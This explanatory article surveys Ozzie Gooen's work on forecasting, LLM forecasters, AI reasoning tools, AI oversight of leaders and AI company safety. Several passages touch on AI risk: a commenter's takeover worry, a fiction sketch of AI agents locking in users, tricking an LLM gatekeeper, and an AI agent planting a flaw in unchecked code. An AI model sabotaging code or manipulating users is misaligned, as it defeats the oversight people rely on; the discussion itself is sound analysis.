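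The organisers called the work an exploration and said no single result was highly robust. They had run two earlier pilots with about a tenth of the forecasting effort, and in both the group predicted the evaluations poorly. They added the online workers only after the main experiment had finished, and didn't tell them who the evaluator was. The 95% confidence intervals for the two groups overlapped for most of the experiment. Van Nostrand had read the forecasters' arguments before she judged the claims, so the forecasters may have influenced the answers they were predicting.

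Most of the improvement came from the first two predictions on each claim, so two or three forecasters might have been enough, at a much lower cost. But the first person to answer was often one of the best, and later forecasters could see the average and may have stayed close to it. The organisers also suspected that much of the gain came from widening Van Nostrand's overconfident first guesses. If so, a simple formula could have produced part of the improvement.

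One commenter asked why a busy researcher shouldn't hire ten people, let them investigate, and pay them according to how useful their work was. The commenter argued that judging research is usually much easier than doing it, and that an employer can reward a clear explanation or an employee who points out the employer's bias. A forecaster who thinks the evaluator is biased, by contrast, earns money by predicting the bias.

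Gooen replied that forecasters can learn from each other and from the group's average, and that a standard process is easier to improve with statistics on accuracy and calibration. He agreed that forecasting was less flexible and would probably be relatively expensive in the short term. The organisers had suggested asking forecasters for their own opinions as well as predictions of the evaluator's. Somebody who predicts her accurately but disagrees with her may know something she doesn't. Asking for both would address part of the commenter's objection, but the organisers hadn't tested the idea.

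### Markets, tournaments and contracts

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as a probability. In a forecasting tournament, participants state probabilities and compete for points or prizes without staking money. Gooen has long preferred tournaments. In 2018 he said he had never seen anyone subsidise markets well for even a few dozen useful questions, and his evaluation scheme would need thousands. Legality also mattered, since markets were often illegal or close to it while tournaments were not, according to *Conversation on forecasting with Vaniver and Ozzie Gooen*.

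Prediction markets have since become legal and popular in the US. Gooen wrote in 2026 that this had seemed very unlikely to him four to six years earlier. He said people had long expected public markets in the US to be "sleazy/predatory in ways similar to sports gambling", which was one reason he preferred Metaculus to markets like Kalshi. He found much of the current market "quite miserable", but saw serious uses for it if large, experienced financial institutions adopted it for purposes such as hedging. For instance, a shipping company could buy contracts that pay out if a canal closes, much as it buys insurance.

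QURI's Metaforecast, also now closed, let people search the forecasts of many platforms in one place. But two forecasts on the same subject may not be comparable. One site's 30% might come from five hobbyists and another's from traders with a lot of money at stake. Two questions that look alike may have different deadlines or use different sources to decide the answer. Track records are also hard to compare, because a site that asks easy questions will get better scores.

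*Accuracy Agreements* (2023) proposed a contract for organisations that want forecasts but don't want to run a market. The client publishes a list of questions, say 50 quantities that it will be able to look up in a year, with a rough starting forecast for each. Forecasting firms then bid for the contract. The winner submits a probability distribution for every quantity, and a year later the client pays it according to how much its forecasts improved on the starting ones.

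Gooen suggested a rate of $10,000 per bit of information. At that rate, a firm earns $10,000 if its forecasts gave the actual results, on average, twice as much probability as the starting forecasts did. A firm that expects to earn $25,000 might bid $23,000 for the contract, so competition should stop the client from paying much for easy improvements. The client also doesn't need to choose a forecasting method, because the winner can hire experts, build a model or subsidise a prediction market.

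Gooen named several obstacles: the contracts might count as gambling, few firms could take on the financial risk, and somebody would have to build the software and settle the questions. When a commenter wondered whether any use was promising enough to justify a pilot, he suggested forecasts about cultivated meat for an EA funder, or construction costs for a government megaproject. He also conceded that under these contracts the client or a third party has to write and score the questions, which forecasting firms often do under ordinary contracts. He wanted to begin with contracts under about $5,000, but reported no trial.

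### Forecasts about many questions at once

In May 2024 Gooen proposed that forecasters submit programs, which he called scorable functions, instead of single answers. Each function returns a probability distribution for any input within a stated range. One function could forecast life expectancy for every country and every year to 2100, which would otherwise take thousands of separate forecasts. Forecasters could write the functions in Squiggle or another language.

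Suppose two forecasters submit such functions, and the organisers later score them on Japan and Kenya in 2027. Both functions give a central estimate of 84.5 years for Japan and 65 for Kenya. The first function puts a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5 years around each estimate, and the second uses a standard deviation of 2 years. The reported figures turn out to be 85 and 67. The log score now uses the height of each distribution's curve at the reported figure.

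| Function | Japan | Kenya | Average log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of 0.5 years | -1.0 | -11.9 | -6.5 |
| Standard deviation of 2 years | -2.4 | -3.0 | -2.7 |

The more confident function does better on Japan but loses overall because it gives almost no probability to the result for Kenya. Since the forecasters didn't know which countries would count, they had to get their uncertainty right for every country.

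A commenter objected that most forecasters rely on intuition, which is hard to turn into code. For example, someone might expect life expectancy to follow its recent trend until a cure for cancer around 2030 raises it by three years in rich countries, and by less in poor ones two years later. The commenter thought that sentence described the view better than a function would. Gooen answered that nobody can score the sentence, because it doesn't include how uncertain its author is. He thought a simple trend with the right amount of uncertainty would provide about 90% of the benefit, and that a language model could write the code.

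He later said he had become much less enthusiastic about the idea. He expected people to ask a language model for a forecast whenever they needed one, so rating the models themselves would matter more. That removes the main reason for the format, though anyone can still read a function and get the same answer each time they run it.

*Higher-Order Forecasts* (2024), from the same month, is about forecasts of other forecasts. An ordinary forecast might predict America's GDP next year. A second-order forecast might predict how overconfident GDP forecasters will be, or how valuable their forecasts will be. An organisation could use second-order forecasts to decide which questions deserve more work.

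A commenter warned that questions about future forecasts are easier to manipulate, since people who bet on a forecast can profit by distorting it. Gooen agreed that the feedback would be hard to predict and said useful versions would take a lot of experimentation. Another reader suggested using such questions for distant events, so that forecasters could predict next year's forecast for 2050 and be paid next year instead of waiting decades. A third commenter replied that active markets already allow this, because traders can sell when the price moves, and that in inactive markets people have little reason to expect next year's forecast to be right.

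### Do forecasts change decisions?

In March 2024 Gooen released a podcast with the forecaster Eli Lifland on whether forecasting was a promising cause for EA. The earlier *Conversation on forecasting with Vaniver and Ozzie Gooen* describes its author's initial doubt that forecasters study what is easy to measure, which isn't necessarily what matters most.

Gooen and his collaborators also worried, in discussing their 2019 experiment, that some of the most important questions are too confused or open-ended to put into numbers, and that the easiest ones to hand to forecasters may not be the important ones. They imagined an investor who asks a crowd to predict whether she would fund each of many startups. The crowd always says "no" and is right 99 times out of 100, but the one company it misses would have earned most of her profits.

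Even an accurate forecast on an important subject may not affect anyone's choice. If a funder will support a project with at least a 20% chance of success, raising the estimate from 60% to 70% does not change the decision. People may also not use a forecast that could have helped them, as seems to have happened with the estimate of EA billionaires in QURI's 2022 contest.

The case for forecasting is stronger when an organisation has to make many similar judgements. *Amplifying generalist research via forecasting* proposed using forecasters as a first filter for hundreds of factual claims, so that senior researchers could concentrate on the difficult ones. Work a tenth as good might still be worthwhile at a hundredth of the cost. Junior researchers could also show their ability by predicting what senior ones would conclude. But the experiment measured how well people predicted Van Nostrand's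 judgements, and nobody had to make a decision based on the results.

### Language models as forecasters

In 2024 Gooen expected language models to gradually dominate open forecasting platforms. At the time they were well behind skilled people. In regular Metaculus contests, a team of the best AI forecasting bots answers the same questions as a team of professional forecasters. The bots trailed by 11.3 points per question in the third quarter of 2024 and by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Human Superforecasters* (Lu, 2025) tested models on 464 Metaculus questions. The best models apparently beat the general crowd but were significantly worse than superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records.

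By 2026 the difference had almost disappeared. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reported that the bots trailed the professionals by 1.25 points in spring and 0.26 in summer, and the summer difference was far too small to be statistically significant. Professionals still took the top four individual places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten the season before. Most bots were much worse than the best ones, and a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by about 12 points.

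The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) reported a similar result in July. On ForecastBench, the institute's own benchmark, the accuracy of several systems could not be distinguished from that of superforecasters. One system, from the company Cassi AI, also ranked above them for the first time on questions from forecasting platforms, which often require judgement about unusual events.

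Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the institute was comparing improving machines with predictions that superforecasters had made in 2024. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but the institute itself warned that its statistical adjustment becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new human round for autumn 2026. The Metaculus contests don't have this problem, because people and bots answer the same questions in the same season. *AI Forecasting in 2026* cautioned that information about the answers can leak to models in tests on past events, and the contests avoid this too.

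Another objection is that ForecastBench gives its forecasters the market price on some questions. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that 442 entrants did worse than the price they had received, and that no entrant clearly beat it after he corrected for running 527 tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. A tie between those two is therefore weak evidence of forecasting skill, since both might have tied by staying near the price.

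The system in *AIA Forecaster* (2025) was less accurate than active prediction markets, but its forecasts combined with the markets' were more accurate than the markets' alone.

The Metaculus Cup, which anyone can enter, is the most direct test of Gooen's prediction about open platforms. In August 2026, partway through the summer season, de Neufville counted bots in five of the top ten places, including first (*Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026). He works with a company that makes such bots, but the standings are public. A year earlier, he had written that models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. Bots don't dominate the platform yet, but the results are moving in the direction Gooen predicted.

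If a model can forecast a thousand cases for a few dollars, most of the remaining cost of prediction-augmented evaluation is in writing the questions and resolving them, which means deciding the answers. In January 2025 Gooen published an early exploration of using AI to resolve questions. An AI could resolve far more questions than Van Nostrand could, and apply the same instructions to all of them. But forecasters would then earn money by predicting the answers the AI gives, including its mistakes, so somebody would still have to check a random sample by hand.

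## What does he think language models can do for reasoning and for institutions?

Gooen wants large language models (LLMs) to do more than forecast. In June 2024 he defined an epistemic process as any set of procedures for doing analysis, from one journalist working alone to a network of people and software. In an LLM-based epistemic process, LLMs do most or all of the work, though he expected their share to start at perhaps 10% and grow.

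He thought models could already attempt nearly every step: choosing the questions, collecting data, emailing an expert, building a numerical model, making the forecast and presenting the result to a particular reader. A trusted system might eventually act on some results itself, for example by ordering vitamin D supplements instead of writing a report on vitamin D. He added that a model that can do a step may not do it cheaply or well.

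Gooen expected these processes to be much easier to study than human analysts. Ten researchers can examine the same model at once, run it 500 times, or change one part and see the effect. They can also give a model only documents from before a certain date and ask it to predict what came next, whereas a human expert can't forget what has happened since. Because the answers can leak into such tests, he recommended scoring models on events after their release. However, ambitious systems need a lot of scaffolding, the software around a model that fits it to a task. Scaffolding changes often and differs from team to team, which removes some of the advantage.

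He thought the most likely failure was that nonprofit work in this area would have no effect. A small group might spend a year on scaffolding, and then an AI company might build the same ability into its next model. Startups might build the obvious applications.

A commenter doubted that good forecasts would lead to good decisions. Suppose a foreign government has refused for twenty years to sign an agreement with the United States, and a forecaster gives it a 10% chance. A new ambassador then visits every member of parliament, promises that the US will owe them for their public support, and gets the agreement within a year. The forecast was reasonable, but the result depended on the ambassador's plan. The commenter doubted that models could invent such plans, judge their chances accurately, or get anyone to use the results.

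Gooen replied that people also struggle to forecast the effects of different choices, and that AI could probably do about as well. He agreed that some kinds of invention would be hard for AI to beat for a while, but thought models could take over a lot of ordinary strategic work, such as the work hedge fund researchers do. He didn't explain why a decision-maker would act on the results.

### AI intellectuals

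By February 2025 Gooen was arguing that developers could use existing technology to build an "AI intellectual", his term for software that can do trustworthy high-level strategic analysis. He thought people overrated the difficulty, because the writers whom effective altruists trust most, such as the blogger Scott Alexander, mainly analyse public information and have no special access that a machine would lack. Most executives, he said, spend less than 20% of their time on high-level strategy, and probably got their jobs through many other skills. His work on Squiggle AI had also shown him how much simple instructions and software could improve a model's output. His argument shows that the necessary information is available, but not that good judgement is easy to copy, since millions of people can already read what Alexander reads.

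Another doubt is whether AI can be trained to be good at strategy. AI has improved quickly at coding and mathematics, where a computer can often check the answer, but strategy is much harder to check. Gooen answered that models were also improving at the parts of programming that are hard to verify, and that human intellectuals get little feedback either. In the comments he suggested that a person or an AI could recommend a strategy today, and the most trusted AI available in ten years could rate it. Meanwhile, forecasters would predict that rating. This is prediction-augmented evaluation with a future AI as the evaluator. It would give forecasters something definite to predict, but developers would have no actual ratings to learn from for ten years.

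Gooen also denied that a trustworthy AI intellectual would be inherently dangerous. People already defer to human intellectuals with serious biases. He found it plausible that an AI could be twice as effective as the best human intellectuals and safer to take advice from. People could then use it to help decide whether to build a stronger one. He allowed that a system 100 times as effective might not be safe, especially if it arrived quickly. The argument depends heavily on the AI being "safer to take advice from", and an adviser's honesty can be as hard to check as its strategy.

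One commenter feared that strategic skill would be the last step towards AI powerful enough to take over the world, and that this work might bring such AI closer. Gooen thought this view was "too clean". He expected models to get better at different aspects of strategy over a long period, with limited effects. He guessed that a company with a 10% better strategist might become 5% more effective each year. Narrower training could provide many of the same gains, so AI companies would have less need for a separate strategist. An AI intellectual could also be slow, cost $10 an hour and have no power to act, and developers could restrict it to being a tool.

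That restriction protects people only while everyone with the technology follows it, since another developer could connect the same model to software that acts on its advice. Gooen was unsure which work in this area was best, and recommended choosing projects with a high ratio of reward to risk.

Part of his reassurance was that few people care about accurate analysis. He thought popular commentators were better at marketing than at research, and that even a 50% improvement in forecasting accuracy would take time for many people to notice. This makes a sudden upheaval less likely, but it also makes AI intellectuals less useful as a defence against other dangers, and he wanted them partly for that purpose. His own essay met some of this resistance when one reader stopped at a paragraph that sounded machine-written. Gooen explained that he had written the piece himself and then used a model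 to edit it.

In *A Sketch of AI-Driven Epistemic Lock-In*, a short piece of fiction set in 2028, Gooen (2025) imagined how accurate AI could lose. People choose AI reasoning agents that match their politics. The most accurate agent is slow, expensive and off-putting to talk to. It wins bets against its rivals at first. The rivals then adopt its beliefs about facts that will soon be settled, but keep their users by developing worldviews that are very hard to test. Eventually most people are permanently committed to one agent. Gooen left open how much advantage honest systems would have in persuading people.

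### RoastMyPost

In December 2025 QURI released RoastMyPost, which uses language models to look for errors in blog posts and research documents. A user pastes in a text or its web address, chooses some checkers, and gets comments in the margin within about five minutes.

Most of the checkers split the document into chunks and examine each separately. The fact checker looks up claims with Perplexity, an AI search service, and then judges them. The maths checker tries to recalculate results with ordinary software before it falls back on a model. The forecast checker finds probabilities in the text, makes its own forecast of the same events and flags large differences. The link checker uses no AI and tests only whether a page exists. The fallacy checker ends with an extra step in which a model reads the whole post and removes some of the comments.

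In *Announcing RoastMyPost* (2025), Gooen called the rate of false alarms "significant" but gave no figure. Users supplied examples. One author received a fact check stating that there are more farmed chickens than shrimp, apparently because the fact checker had confused the number killed with the number alive. Another author had written that a claim lacked empirical support, and a checker flagged that statement as lacking empirical support.

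A third author commented on the LessWrong copy of *Announcing RoastMyPost* that the tool had found two real errors, one of them an extra "the". The fallacy checker also kept flagging wild leaps of logic in the introduction that the second half of the post justified.

False alarms are a serious problem because most claims in a careful post are true. Suppose a post makes 100 claims and two are wrong. A checker that catches both but also flags 10% of the true claims produces about twelve warnings, ten of which waste the author's time.

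Gooen preferred showing too many errors to too few, and recommended using the tool to flag possible problems for a person to check. Several users liked it, especially for typos, but one found asking Claude directly more useful overall. Gooen had predicted a similar failure in 2024, in which a general model would make a nonprofit's scaffolding unnecessary. When he tried a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, in the fallacy checker, the results seemed a bit better, but it cost much more. He had hoped to spend about a third of the year on RoastMyPost, but QURI went into maintenance mode six months after the tool's release.

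### Opinion fuzzing and structured disagreement

In *Opinion Fuzzing* (2025), Gooen proposed a way to measure how much a model's answer depends on the wording of the question. He suggested putting a question to several models in many different wordings, and having each model answer as different characters, such as a sceptic or an industry expert.

In his invented example, a user asks whether American solar capacity will exceed 500 gigawatts by 2030. A single call to Claude gives about 65%. The user then makes 400 calls, one for each combination of twenty wordings, five models and four characters. The median answer is 62%, and apart from a few outliers the answers range from 35% to 85%. Asking whether the target is "achievable" raises the estimates by about 12 percentage points. After adjusting for biases like this one, the user settles on 55% to 65%. At the prices Gooen listed, 400 short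 calls cost between $0.11 and $3.80, depending on the model.

The simplest part of the method, combining several answers, already works. Gooen cited an analysis of a 2025 Metaculus contest, which found that combining answers had the second-largest positive effect on the bots' performance. He acknowledged that nobody had tested whether the simulated characters disagree as real experts do. Models also share much of their training data, so they can all agree on a wrong answer. The final range of 55% to 65% therefore measures how closely the models agree after some corrections, and could still be far from the truth. Gooen built a prototype that plots how strongly different models agree with a statement, but it couldn't yet handle 50 or more queries per question.

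Real experts can explain why they disagree, though this takes longer to organise. In a double crux, two people look for a question whose answer would change both their minds. *Can we build a better Public Doublecrux?* (2024), a post on LessWrong, a forum for people interested in rationality, proposes holding these conversations in front of an audience. Facilitators would ask the pair to recap, and spectators would organise the threads of the discussion in a shared document. One commenter suggested that the pair talk in private and publish the conversation only if it succeeded.

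Gooen also used language models to write the Longterm Wiki, a reference site that has had no maintenance since May 2026. The data behind the wiki's *RoastMyPost* entry include scores of 35 for quality and 25 for importance, but the uncertainty field is empty.

### Overseeing leaders with AI

In *A Case for Superhuman Governance, using AI* (2024), Gooen argued that AI could help leaders of governments and companies make better decisions, and could also catch them lying or taking bribes. He imagined organisations avoiding corruption with 99.99% reliability, which he thought impractical with human oversight alone.

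He didn't define that percentage. If it means accepting no more than one bribe in 10,000, an auditor would need to see about 30,000 refusals in a row to be 95% confident that an organisation met the standard. An auditor couldn't test a cabinet minister that many times, but could offer an AI system 30,000 simulated bribes. The result would be useful only if the system behaved the same way outside the test, and it would provide little evidence about whether the minister would take a bribe.

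He proposed that governments use these standards to regulate AI companies. A government would start with strict rules that let a company develop only limited systems. To meet the rules, the company would use these systems to build better governance tools, such as one that scans executives' messages for misconduct. Regulators and auditors would adopt some of the tools. They would then review the company's record, update the standards, perhaps relax some limits, and repeat the cycle. Gooen wanted independent, adversarial auditors to keep companies from manipulating the process.

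He anticipated the worry that AI in government would make an AI takeover easier, and proposed starting with heavily restricted systems that flag problems but have no executive power. He also worried that flawed tools could make people less vigilant, and said developers should be clear about the tools' limits.

### LLM-secured systems

Few leaders would agree to constant surveillance by other people. Later in June 2024, Gooen described a possible alternative, which he called an LLM-secured system. In this system, a language model holds someone's private data and controls what is revealed, and to whom.

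He compared it to hiring a lawyer to look after your files. If a cousin asks for photographs, the lawyer sends only the ones you are comfortable sharing. In a legal dispute, the lawyer finds the minimum evidence needed to prove you were in Hawaii on a particular date. A model would be much cheaper than a lawyer, and its owner could monitor it constantly and erase its memory.

Suppose a prospective employer logs in to such a system and asks about its owner's career. The software finds the relevant emails and documents. The model reviews its earlier answers to this employer and compares the request with the owner's examples of what to share with different people. If the request seems acceptable, the model writes a job history without the sensitive details, and the employer sees only that. If it is unclear whether to share the information, the model emails the owner for approval. The software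 logs the whole exchange. A fixed limit, such as 20 lines per person per day, reduces the damage if someone tricks the model.

Some cryptographic methods can already answer questions about private data without exposing it. They offer much stronger guarantees than language models but are harder to set up and work for fewer purposes. Gooen considered the models of 2024 too unreliable for most sensitive data. He suggested starting with low-stakes uses, or adding a model to an existing permission system where it could only restrict access further.

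The system could hold an official's private messages and reveal only signs of illegal activity. Human evaluators would check that the AI worked properly without seeing the messages. A commenter on the governance proposal objected that if an American president tells China's leader a white lie to protect a secret, an evaluator can't judge the lie without learning the secret. The commenter also thought governments need some small deceptions to reach compromises. Gooen didn't resolve the problem of the secret. He said people could choose where to apply the systems and introduce them gradually, but he hoped for much less lying.

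### Would institutions use them, and who would gain?

One reader thought the main obstacle was political. Organisations could already ask their leaders to put probabilities on simple predictions, but they rarely do. Someone building a similar product said potential customers showed little excitement about using it to align management teams. Gooen agreed that outside pressure would be critical. But he trusted the best-run companies' methods more than EA's on performance, and expected companies to adopt AI advice that made them money. Oversight is harder to sell because it restricts the people who would have to buy it. It would probably need regulation, an approach Gooen called "perhaps very unlikely".

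Another reader feared that automation would remove a check on power. A leader now needs thousands of officials to carry out a policy, and this may stop some terrible policies. Gooen was sceptical, arguing that small bureaucracies often behave better than large ones and that startups tend to get worse as they grow. The reader replied that successful startups begin with unusually good decision-makers, while governments rely on inherited checks and balances. Gooen answered that he wanted AI to assist and oversee officials, not replace them, and that he could imagine more people working in government. But a leader who wants fewer obstacles could still use AI to replace officials.

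He similarly conceded that LLM-secured systems could help dictators. In a democracy, a party has a reason to monitor its own politicians, since one senator's corruption hurts the others. An autocrat can impose monitoring on everyone else while refusing to be monitored, which would make the regime more stable. Gooen also guessed that the systems would make whistleblowing harder. He still expected them to increase trust and reduce the abuse of data, but didn't estimate whether these benefits would outweigh the help to dictators.

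Another objection was that neural networks are black boxes, so a corrupt developer could hide a bias in one and present its decisions as fair. Gooen replied that people are often black boxes too, and that he would trust a decision recommended by both people and AI more than one recommended by either alone. He added that, for important tasks, models could write ordinary software, which people can inspect more easily.

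### His views on AI companies

Gooen wanted AI companies to be among the first to accept this kind of oversight. In *What’s Going on With OpenAI’s Messaging?* (2024), he accused OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, of making conflicting promises. By his account, it said that the technology it was building would transform the world but was not a threat, and that it cared about safety but would not let safety cost investors anything. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had presented the board as a source of accountability, although he had recently defeated its attempt to fire him.

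Gooen thought Meta was clearer because it openly pursued profit. He found Anthropic somewhat clearer too, since it called AI frightening and accepted some extra cost for safety, though not enough to become irrelevant. He advised people to ignore OpenAI's statements and watch its actions, which looked to him like those of a conventional fast-growing startup.

A commenter pointed out that Gooen had cited no sources for the claims he attributed to OpenAI, and that some might be misinterpretations. This seriously weakens his accusation that OpenAI is inconsistent, especially as many of the lines he put in quotation marks were his own paraphrases. Another reader said Meta was inconsistent too, because its scientist Yann LeCun described human-level AI as far away while Mark Zuckerberg said the company was making real progress towards it. Gooen's advice to judge companies by their actions doesn't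 depend on the disputed quotations, but he gave few examples of those actions.

Gooen published *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?* on June 15, 2026, four days before he announced his move to Google DeepMind. He argued that companies could reserve their most expensive safety measures for the few tasks where a mistake might be catastrophic, in response to the common objection that a company with such measures will lose to competitors without them. If one action in 1,000 costs 100 times the usual amount, the total cost rises by only about 10%.

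The result depends on how many tasks need this treatment. Gooen wrote of covering less than 1% of them. At 1%, the same measures would almost double the total cost, while measures that cost ten times the usual amount would add about 9%. He suggested that companies could also limit critical work to a few tasks, much as they give only a few employees access to the bank account.

A commenter noted that AI companies already screen prompts for dangerous uses. Gooen replied that those filters mainly refuse hazardous requests, such as how to build a bomb. He was proposing more care with legitimate work, such as managing a database for a nuclear weapons programme. He acknowledged that the plan would fail if there were too many risky tasks to isolate, though he didn't expect this. It could also fail if a dangerous task looked routine. For example, an AI agent could plant a flaw in ordinary code, where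 the company had decided not to pay for extra checks.
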